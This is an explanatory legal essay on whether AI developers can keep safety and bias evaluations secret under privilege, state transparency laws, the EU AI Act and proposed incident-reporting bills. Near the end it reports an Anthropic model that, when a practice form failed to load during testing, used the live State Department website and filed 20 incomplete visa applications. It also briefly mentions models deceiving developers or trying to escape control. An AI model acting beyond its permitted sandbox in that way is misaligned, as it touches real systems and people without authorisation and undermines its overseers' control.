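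When OpenAI and Anthropic sought their opponents' prompts, they were in a much better position than a family suing over harm to a relative, because each company could test its own model with any prompt. A court that saw no compelling need in their cases might reasonably find that the family has a substantial need if it has never had access to the version of the model that caused the harm. A developer could weaken that argument by preserving the model and letting the family's expert test it, much as Target gave plaintiffs exact copies of its data.

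Even with access to the model, the plaintiff still could not find out what the developer knew before the release. If the plaintiff repeats a test and finds that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of fifty, the company can say it didn't know. The original dated score is the best evidence against that defence, and no later test can replace it. This is a good reason for a judge to order disclosure of the work product, even if the test itself is easy to repeat.

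### When an AI agent runs the evaluation

Counsel might also have an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, write and run the prompts, grade the answers and draft the report. A company that wanted to keep this work privileged would probably cite Judge Jed Rakoff's 2026 opinion in *United States v. Heppner*.

Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence. He later shared them with his lawyers. Judge Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, and the documents did not reflect their strategy.

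But Rakoff, citing *Kovel*, added that if counsel had directed Heppner to use Claude, the AI "might arguably be said to have functioned" like a trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats this as an invitation to lawyers. The invitation is cautious, since Rakoff did not have to decide the question. He also wrote, quoting a law professor, that privileges require "a trusting human relationship", which nobody can have with Claude. The two statements are compatible if the client has that relationship with the lawyer and the AI only assists the lawyer, as an accountant like Kovel might.

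An AI developer could avoid some of Heppner's problems by running its own model on its own computers, so that no outside company has to see the data, and by having counsel give the instructions. The purpose of the test would still matter, as would *Kovel*'s limits. An expert who generates new evidence about a model, whether a human or an AI agent, is not translating the client's words for the lawyer. Rakoff's remark would therefore help more with the discrimination test than with the test that company policy requires.

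A Michigan judge took a different view of AI in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, on the same day that Rakoff first announced his ruling. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had used AI to prepare the case, and the judge protected the material as work product. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes the judge's remark that AI programs "are tools, not persons". Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* suggests that whether AI is treated as a tool or an agent could matter more as these systems become more autonomous. Treating it as a tool is simpler for a developer's counsel, who can then claim its output as their own work without relying on *Kovel*.

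Whichever description a court prefers, it may ask whose thinking the prompts reveal. The lawyers in *Tremblay* had written the prompts, and Workday's lawyers had chosen the data. If a lawyer tells an agent to look for discrimination, and the agent decides which groups to compare and what to ask, the prompts reveal very little of the lawyer's thinking. A plaintiff could then argue that the prompts are at most fact work product. A lawyer who designs the comparisons and approves the test plan has a better claim to the stronger protection for opinion work product.

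A lawyer's direction may matter less in a civil lawsuit. According to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, Rakoff applied the common-law standard for work product in criminal cases, which requires that material be prepared at a lawyer's request. The federal civil rule also covers documents that a party prepares for itself because it expects litigation. A developer's employees could therefore sometimes claim protection for an agent's report without a lawyer's instruction, but not for tests they would have run regardless of litigation.

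Agents could also make two-track evaluations much cheaper. Cost deterred many companies from running a second investigation after a data breach. A developer whose agents can already run an evaluation may need little more than extra computing time to run a separate one for counsel. That makes an honest separation of legal and business testing more practical, but it also makes private rehearsal easier, because counsel's agents could try a hundred versions of a test before the business team ran one.

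## Which disclosure duties limit what an AI developer could withhold?

People normally have to sue to get a developer's test results. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish some results even without a lawsuit, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The European Commission has been able to demand much more since August 2026. None of these laws is likely to end the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice, but privilege does not cover facts, so it is a poor defence against a duty to report a result.

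### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

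*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks and how it reviews those assessments before releasing a model. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include these summaries in a system card, a developer's public report on a model's tests.

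Other information goes only to the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from California's public records law.

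SB 53 has no clause on privilege. It lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A developer could argue that the last ground covers privileged material, but privilege only permits a company to withhold its lawyers' advice and doesn't require it to. Still, courts rarely treat a statute's silence as abolishing privilege. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court held that privilege limits the tax authority's broad power to demand documents. A court would therefore probably let a developer keep its lawyer's memo secret, but probably wouldn't let it omit a test result from the required summary just because the result also appears in the memo.

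The duties are narrow. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Dangerous advice from a chatbot to one patient does not qualify, and neither does a model's discrimination against tenants. A model deceiving its developer can count as a critical safety incident, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

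SB 53 may do more to weaken privilege claims indirectly. It turns a company's own testing policy into a legal duty, which further weakens a work-product claim over those tests. If a developer redacts a published document, it must keep the full version for five years and describe, as far as it safely can, what it removed and why. A plaintiff will then know that the full version exists and can ask for it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that publishes reassuring results while its lawyers hold worse ones could break this rule.

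### New York, and a possible federal override

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025. Andrews reported for the IAPP that the final text closely followed parts of California's law and covered companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Amendments that Hochul signed on March 27, 2026 brought the act even closer to California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. Developers do not have to comply until January 1, 2027.

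From then on, they must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, as in California. They must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. Of the two, the audits would have mattered more for secrecy, because an auditor with its own legal duties is harder to present as counsel's assistant. The law follows California's closely, so it probably also leaves privilege to the ordinary rules.

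SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law that does so. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. If Congress did override both states' laws, developers would no longer have to publish these summaries, but their test results would not become privileged, and a plaintiff could still request them in discovery.

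### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act gives regulators more direct access. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has already sent information requests to more than 30 providers, as reported in GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

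Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the technical documents providers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. It contains no exception for privileged material. A lawyer may answer for the company, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

The European Commission can also test the model itself. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to demand source code, model weights and the same access that employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the testers do. Even if a developer kept its lawyers' test secret, the Commission could run a similar one. It would learn how the model behaves, but not what the developer had known earlier.

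The Code of Practice is voluntary but adds a duty for developers that sign it. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms, must send the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put the model on the market. According to A&O Shearman, the report includes the risks, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. It goes to the regulator, so the public may see much less of it. Providers may also show compliance in ways other than the Code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

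### Akzo Nobel and the in-house lawyer

Developers can also claim less privilege in Brussels than in the United States. In 2003 Commission officials investigating a suspected cartel searched the British offices of Akzo Nobel and its subsidiary Akcros, and copied emails between Akcros's general manager and an in-house Akzo lawyer who belonged to the Dutch bar. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled that privilege did not cover the emails. According to a solicitor quoted in New Law Journal's *Akzo Nobel ruling weakens in-house professional privilege* (2010), the court reasoned that an in-house lawyer's "economic dependence" on his employer makes him less independent than a lawyer in private practice.

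The rule still stands. Arthur Cox reports that a recent Commission policy brief rejected extending privilege to in-house lawyers in competition investigations. Some countries, including Ireland, grant broader privilege under their own law, but a company cannot rely on national rules when the Commission investigates it under EU law.

*Akzo Nobel* was a competition case, and the EU courts have not yet applied it to the AI Act. White & Case's *Navigating legal professional privilege under EU law in the age of AI* explains that a later ruling, *Orde van Vlaamse Balies*, extended EU privilege to legal advice in every field. That helps AI developers, but the privilege still covers only outside lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Baker McKenzie's *European Union Competition Investigations* considers it "highly likely" that EU privilege applies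 under the Digital Markets Act, another law the Commission enforces against technology companies. There is perhaps an 85% chance that the *Akzo Nobel* limit also applies to AI Act investigations.

For a developer in San Francisco, this would expose advice from its general counsel and its American law firm, both of which a US court would protect. Hiring a law firm in Brussels would not be enough to protect a safety evaluation. White & Case notes that EU privilege covers a company's preparatory documents only if the company created them exclusively to seek legal advice from an outside lawyer. An evaluation that engineers also use would not meet that requirement, which is much stricter than the D.C. Circuit's "a primary purpose" test.

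Deleting the documents would be even riskier. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* describes a case about industrial bags in which the fine rose by 10%, or €10.5 million, because an employee destroyed a document, even though the company later produced a copy. In the Meta litigation, by contrast, surviving copies were the company's best defence.

### Does a system card give up the rest?

A developer that publishes a score may waive privilege over the work behind it, but only if that work was privileged in the first place. Most raw logs from a release test never were. Waiver is therefore mainly a concern for tests that counsel ran and for counsel's comments on drafts of the card.

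US courts have usually limited how far statements made outside a lawsuit waive privilege. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), a lawyer had described conversations with his client in a book, and the Second Circuit held that the client had waived privilege only for the conversations in the book. Judge Beeler similarly did not treat Workday's public fact sheet as a waiver. Reporting ordinary test results in a system card should therefore not waive privilege for a lawyer's separate memo.

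However, a developer that defends itself by citing a good score in its card from counsel's test should expect to lose protection for the test data, and a judge may order it to produce the bad scores as well. Georgia-Pacific lost protection for its data after it published its conclusions and planned to use them in court. The developer could argue that SB 53 forced it to publish, and courts are more forgiving when a company had no choice. But the law requires only summaries, so anything more that a developer puts in its card is voluntary.

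### Sharing results with outside evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. A developer that gave such an evaluator a privileged memo would probably waive attorney-client privilege, even with a confidentiality agreement. METR would not qualify under *Kovel*, because it forms and publishes its own judgements.

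A developer might argue that evaluators with employee-like access should count as employees, since some courts have extended privilege to contractors who do an employee's job. Anthropic would find that argument hard to make because it wants evaluators to be independent and to hold no equity in the company. A company that publicly describes its evaluators as outsiders would have trouble persuading a judge to treat them as employees.

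Work product protection is harder to lose, because a company usually loses it only by giving the material to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it on to one. The D.C. Circuit held in *United States v. Deloitte* (2010) that sharing work product with an independent auditor did not waive the protection, and the Sixth Circuit later held the same for FirstEnergy. An evaluator that publishes its findings is more likely than an auditor to pass on protected material, but a developer can reduce that risk by keeping the right to remove confidential passages.

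### Showing a regulator but nobody else

Selective waiver is the idea that a company can show privileged material to a regulator and still withhold it from everyone else. The Eighth Circuit accepted it in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), after a company gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) its lawyers' report on alleged bribery. The court feared that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate.

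Nearly every other federal appeals court that has considered selective waiver has rejected it. The most important ruling for AI developers is *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), because it comes from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. The court reasoned that privilege exists to encourage clients to be frank with their lawyers, while selective waiver encourages them to share documents with the government. It also refused to make an exception for documents shared under a confidentiality agreement with the government.

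Congress considered a general rule on selective waiver when it enacted Federal Rule of Evidence 502 in 2008, but left it out. Under Rule 502, a company that voluntarily gives privileged material to a federal agency loses protection for that material, but it loses protection for undisclosed material on the same subject only if fairness requires the two to be considered together. Congress has allowed banks to give privileged material to their supervisors without waiving privilege, but SB 53 gives AI developers no similar protection.

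A developer has a stronger claim to privilege over documents it gives a regulator if it was forced to hand them over and objected first. After Congress subpoenaed the Minnesota tobacco papers, most of the courts McDermott listed found that privilege had not been waived. An American developer that has to give the Commission its general counsel's memo should therefore object in writing first, so that it can still claim privilege in the United States.

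### Redaction without a lawyer

A developer that wants to keep test results from the public often doesn't need privilege, since it can decline to publish them or black them out. A recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a believable commercial and safety reason unrelated to legal advice.

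METR's access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which put the central estimate just below two but called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Readers could see that METR and Anthropic disagreed, but could not see most of the evidence behind the disagreement.

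If Anthropic had instead tried to make this research privileged, it would have had to restrict who could read it, whereas redaction let its engineers and executives use everything. But redaction offers much less protection in a lawsuit, because a US judge can order a company to produce trade secrets and limit who sees them.

The Commission must protect business secrets when it gives others access to its files, but a company cannot refuse to give the Commission a document just because it contains a business secret. The Commission can require the company to justify each confidentiality claim and describe each redaction, much as a US court requires a privilege log.

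### What may a whistleblower hand over?

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not when they tell a newspaper. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger.

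This section of SB 53 has no exception for privileged material. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, does have one, which lets an employer discipline an employee who breaches lawyer-client confidentiality. A whistleblower could argue that the legislature deliberately left the exception out of SB 53. The developer would reply that legislators do not weaken such an old protection without saying so. The question seems unsettled.

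With some exceptions, the SEC does not pay whistleblowers for information they learned through privileged communications. The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, does not override legal privilege.

An employee can avoid most of this difficulty by reporting a test score instead of a lawyer's opinion of it. If she gives the attorney general a privileged memo, she cannot waive the privilege, because it belongs to the company. The state might learn from the memo what to look for but be unable to use it in court.

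### What remains secret

The table shows what a large developer could still withhold after meeting all these duties, assuming that it has not waived privilege and that the Commission needs the material to assess compliance.

| Material | From the public | From the European Commission | From a US plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk results for a released model | No, but a summary is enough | No | No |
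| Full transcripts of those tests | Yes | No | No, though a judge may limit who reads them |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Yes; California receives a summary | No | Probably not |
| A discrimination test run only for US counsel | Yes | Probably not | Probably, in northern California |
| A memo from the general counsel | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Advice from an outside EEA lawyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

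A developer also has some control over how much there is to disclose. SB 53 requires it to describe its thresholds and tests, but the developer chooses them. If it chooses a narrow set of tests and follows its framework exactly, its published summary can be complete and still leave out a danger that nobody measured.

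## Would stronger protection produce more safety research?

Supporters of stronger legal protection think that if test results can become evidence in lawsuits against a company, it may choose not to test, and then nobody learns of the danger. Opponents reply that protection lets a company know about a danger without fixing it. Either can happen, depending largely on how much a repair would cost.

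### An example with numbers

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its product has a defect. In arbitrary units, an unrepaired defect will cost the company 100 in damages. A test costs 2 and always finds a defect. Knowing the answer is worth 5 for planning, for example in setting aside the right amount of money. If a plaintiff proves that the company knew of the defect and left it, the damages rise by 50. A repair ends all liability.

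| Choice | Expected cost | If repair costs 120 | If repair costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.2 × 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Test and repair | 2 − 5 + 0.2 × repair cost | 21 | 3 |
| Test, no repair, results disclosed | 2 − 5 + 0.2 × 150 | 27 | 27 |
| Test, no repair, results privileged | 2 − 5 + 0.2 × 100 | 17 | 17 |

When repair costs 120, a company that expects to disclose its results does best not to test. With privilege, it tests but does not repair the defect, so customers are in as much danger as they would be without privilege. When repair costs 30, the company tests and repairs with or without privilege.

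Privilege can even prevent a repair. Suppose a repair costs 110. Testing, and repairing any defect found, then costs 19 on average, and a company that expects disclosure does both. With privilege, it can leave the defect in place and pay 17 on average.

The case for protection is strongest when a company cannot tell in advance how expensive a repair will be. Suppose one defect in five costs 30 to repair and the rest cost 200. If the company expects disclosure, testing has an expected cost of 22.2, because the company would leave the expensive defects unrepaired and pay the extra damages. It therefore does not test. With privilege, the expected cost falls to 14.2, so the company tests and repairs the cheap defects it finds. This scenario is fairly realistic, since companies often test partly to find out how serious a problem is.

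The company also has to believe that the privilege will hold. When repair costs 120, testing and leaving the defect unrepaired is cheaper than not testing only if the company is more than 70% sure of winning the privilege dispute. Under current law, a developer that tests for dangerous capabilities under its own safety policy is much less likely than that to win.

The example includes only what the company pays, which may be much less than the harm. Many victims never sue, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. If 100 did cover all the harm, spending 120 on a repair would be wasteful. The example also leaves out customers who leave, laws that require testing, and other companies that could have learned from a published result.

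It also assumes that testing does not make a defect easier for outsiders to discover. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) assumes the opposite in a model of pollution, where a regulator is more likely to catch a firm that has investigated itself. Suppose the regulator sets fines so that the expected fine for such a firm equals the harm it causes. The firm then has the right incentive to repair. But a firm that stays ignorant is less likely to be caught, so its expected fine is less than the harm it causes, and ordinary liability produces too little testing.

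In one case, the brewer Coors reviewed its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known of the violations without the company's own review.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's main solution, which does not involve secrecy, is to raise fines for firms that did not investigate. In the numerical example, if damages for an untested defect rose from 100 to 110, not testing would cost 22, so the company would test and repair at a cost of 21, even with full disclosure. But a regulator often cannot see how hard a company looked, so they suggest relying on things it can see, such as whether the company reported the violation or corrected it.

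### A privilege for self-criticism

US judges have experimented with a self-critical analysis privilege, which does not require a lawyer. It began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), a malpractice case in the federal district court in Washington. Frank Bredice had died at the hospital in 1966, and the plaintiff wanted the minutes of staff reviews of his death. Judge Corcoran refused to order their release. He reasoned that doctors would stop criticising each other's work if their remarks could later help a plaintiff, and that patients would suffer as a result. A plaintiff could overcome the privilege only by showing "exceptional necessity".

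Companies soon claimed the same privilege for other kinds of safety review. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), a ship's officer had slipped on deck and injured his back, which he blamed on oil from a leaking mooring device. He asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee, but the trial judge let the cruise line withhold most of them, and he lost before a jury. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial, holding that the privilege does not cover voluntary, routine safety reviews conducted before an accident.

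The court thought companies would rarely give up product safety reviews, because they want to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for making dangerous products. It noted that carmakers had continued testing even after an internal cost memo exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. It also warned that a privilege for these reviews would be an "enormous obstacle" to proving that a manufacturer had concealed a health hazard, and cited *Cipollone*, the smoking case against Liggett.

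The carmakers are a fair example, but the court could cite only the tests that companies ran, not those they avoided. At Brown & Williamson, J. Kendrick Wells still wanted fewer research reports years after he had proposed a way to make them privileged. He evidently did not think he could rely on privilege, which suggests that weak or uncertain protection does little to encourage research.

The Ninth Circuit was more sympathetic to investigations after an accident, when fear of disclosure is more likely to stifle candour. It also thought it might be unfair to make a company hand over self-criticism that the government had required. An AI developer could cite that remark to protect the risk assessments that California's SB 53 requires. But the developer must publish summaries of many of those assessments, and the privilege covers only material kept confidential.

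Other courts have been wary too. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to let a university withhold peer reviews from an investigation of alleged discrimination. Lindsay and Solbakken wrote in *Dispelling Suspicions as to the Existence of the Self-Evaluative Privilege* that the privilege had led a "badgered existence" in the Second Circuit.

According to *In re Block Island Fishing, Inc* (2018), federal trial courts now tend to use a four-part test based partly on *Dowling*. The material must come from a critical self-analysis, the public must have a strong interest in the free flow of such information, disclosure must threaten that flow, and the company must have kept the material confidential. An AI developer would struggle most with the third requirement, because it would have to persuade a judge that disclosure would stop it from testing, even though frontier developers already test their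 models and publish some of the results.

### What happened when states protected environmental audits

State legislatures went further than the courts. *Privilege by Design* (Hester, 2022) counts 27 states that have passed laws since 1993 to protect companies that audit their own compliance with environmental rules. Four more states passed such laws and later repealed them or let them expire. Some of the laws create a privilege, which keeps the audit report out of evidence. Others give immunity from penalties for violations a company finds and reports. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed the privileges.

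These laws partly address the objection that privilege lets a company leave a known danger in place, because in most states a company loses the privilege if it does not promptly correct the violation. In the numerical example, the company with the 120-unit repair would go back to not testing under that condition, since leaving the defect would again cost it 27. A conditional privilege is more useful to a company like Coors, which may be willing to fix a problem but could still face fines for past violations.

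The evidence on whether state environmental audit laws worked is mixed. Two EPA officials, Stoner and Miller (1999), described a survey of companies' auditing practices in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*. The survey found that the laws had no effect on whether companies audited themselves or disclosed violations. The EPA opposed audit privileges, but the survey came from the National Conference of State Legislatures.

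In *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (2008), Guerrero and Innes compared the toxic emissions that plants in 93 industries reported across the fifty states from 1989 to 2003. They estimated that privilege lowered emissions by 8% to 16%, while complete immunity raised them by 5% to 12%. They think privilege encouraged companies to audit, whereas immunity removed much of the reason to prevent violations. They reached the same conclusion about both kinds of law in their published article, *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013).

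This is the best evidence that protection can reduce harm, but it is indirect, because Guerrero and Innes did not observe how often companies audited. If the laws did not change auditing, as the survey found, it is hard to see how privilege lowered emissions. The two effects are also hard to separate, since twenty states had both protections and only six had one without the other. In a state with both, the estimates add up to a fall of only about 4%. Hester, who has worked on audit privilege disputes, concluded in 2022 that nobody knows for certain how much promises of secrecy change companies' behaviour.

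The EPA preferred to reward disclosure. Under its 1995 policy, a company that found a violation through systematic audits could avoid the punitive part of the fine if it reported the violation within 10 days and corrected it within 60. Pfaff and Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, studied the disclosures from 1994 to 1999. According to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, they found that more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. The policy excluded violations that might cause serious harm, which may partly explain the high share.

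### Sharing medical errors

Congress tried a narrower protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals and doctors can voluntarily report errors to a shared safety organisation, which looks for patterns across many providers. The act gives broad protection to "patient safety work product", meaning information that qualifies as part of this joint analysis (The Federal Lawyer, 2013).

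The protection does not cover the patient's medical record or other original records. A patient who received the wrong drug can still obtain the chart that shows the error, but usually not the hospital's report to the safety organisation on why it happened. Other hospitals can learn from the mistake, which they could not do if the hospital's lawyers had kept the analysis to themselves.

A similar law for AI would let plaintiffs obtain test logs and scores but protect a developer's frank account of what went wrong. It would probably encourage sharing more than it would encourage testing. A company afraid that a bad score will prove it knew of a danger would still be afraid, because plaintiffs could still obtain the score.

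### Proposals for AI

In June 2026, U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The bill would require developers of designated models to tell the Secretary of Commerce within seven days about serious incidents and dangerous capabilities, such as a model's attempts to escape human control or its ability to help people make biological weapons.

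In return, nobody could use the report, or material the developer created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer or obtain either in discovery. Submitting privileged material would not waive the privilege, so developers would get the selective waiver that most appeals courts have refused to recognise. But a plaintiff could still sue using information obtained independently. A score from an ordinary release test should remain available, since the developer did not create it solely for the report.

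Another clause, more generous to developers, would stop federal, state and local governments from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. Governments could still use the information to enforce the reporting law itself or deal with a risk to national security or public safety. Environmental groups called many of the audit protections a free pass for polluters, and this clause is open to the same criticism. A state attorney general who learned of a danger from a federal report would have to find other evidence before bringing a case.

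The bill requires developers to report once they know or reasonably believe that something reportable has happened, but it does not require them to run tests. A company could therefore avoid some reports by looking less carefully.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill, the RISE Act, instead made disclosure a condition of immunity. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, Lummis said developers could claim immunity only if they published key design specifications and a model card, which is a public description of what a model can do. The immunity would apply only when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, used the model. The environmental evidence still gives some reason to worry about immunity, because a developer that cannot be sued has less reason to fix the problems it discloses.

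Other lawmakers want to increase AI developers' liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

Developers sometimes report incidents without any of these protections. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form during testing. When the copy failed to load, the model used the live State Department website, and it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in all. Anthropic itself told the government. The department had processed none of the applications, so the disclosure did the company much less harm than admitting to a serious injury would have.

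Frontier developers also run many tests with little hope of keeping the results privileged. Companies hit by data breaches likewise kept investigating after *Capital One* but wrote less down. Stronger protection would therefore probably affect how candidly developers record their findings more than whether they test. They are most likely to avoid tests whose results would be very expensive to act on, such as a long study of whether a popular chatbot harms the people who depend on it. In those cases, privilege is also most likely to lead developers to run the test but leave the problem unfixed.

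Outside researchers could run some of the missing tests. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes a proposal to protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans, and to set up a shared centre that tracks known flaws and what developers do about them. A company would then gain less by not looking for flaws. If an outsider told the company in the example about the 120-unit defect, the company would repair it, because leaving it unrepaired when the company provably knew about it would cost 150.
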